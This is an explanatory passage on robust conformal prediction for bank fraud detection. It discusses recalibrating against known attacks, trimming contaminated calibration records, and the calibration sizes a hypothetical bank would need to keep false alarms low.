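In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) recalibrate the score threshold to restore coverage against a list of known attacks, rather than preparing for every possible change. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender adds it to the list and recalibrates. The researchers tested the method on real-world classification datasets and report that it avoids the heavy computation and overly cautious prediction sets of some worst-case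 methods.

This approach could suit a bank because it could list only feasible attacks. But the guarantee wouldn't cover attacks missing from the list, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to look for them. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also studies calibration on attacked data and derives upper and lower limits on the coverage of attacked inputs.

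According to *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026), deleting suspicious calibration records can sometimes work. The bank would have to choose them using a measure that separates fraud from genuine payments but is unrelated to the detector's score among genuine payments. Suppose 1% of the records are fraudulent. A filter that keeps 95% of the genuine records and 20% of the fraudulent ones would reduce contamination to about 0.2%. If the filter keeps both at the same rate, contamination stays at 1%, and the deletions may still distort the genuine data. Wang's guarantees don't cover adversarial contamination.

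A search found no tests of these prediction-set methods on bank or card payments. The methods also guarantee coverage rather than an FDR limit. If the invented bank flagged every payment whose set excluded "genuine", 90% coverage would allow up to 99,900 false alarms a month. To limit false alarms to about 100 a month, the bank would need 99.99% coverage of genuine payments. Scholten and Günnemann's method with 22 parts would then require at least 220,000 calibration payments, which could again include undetected fraud.
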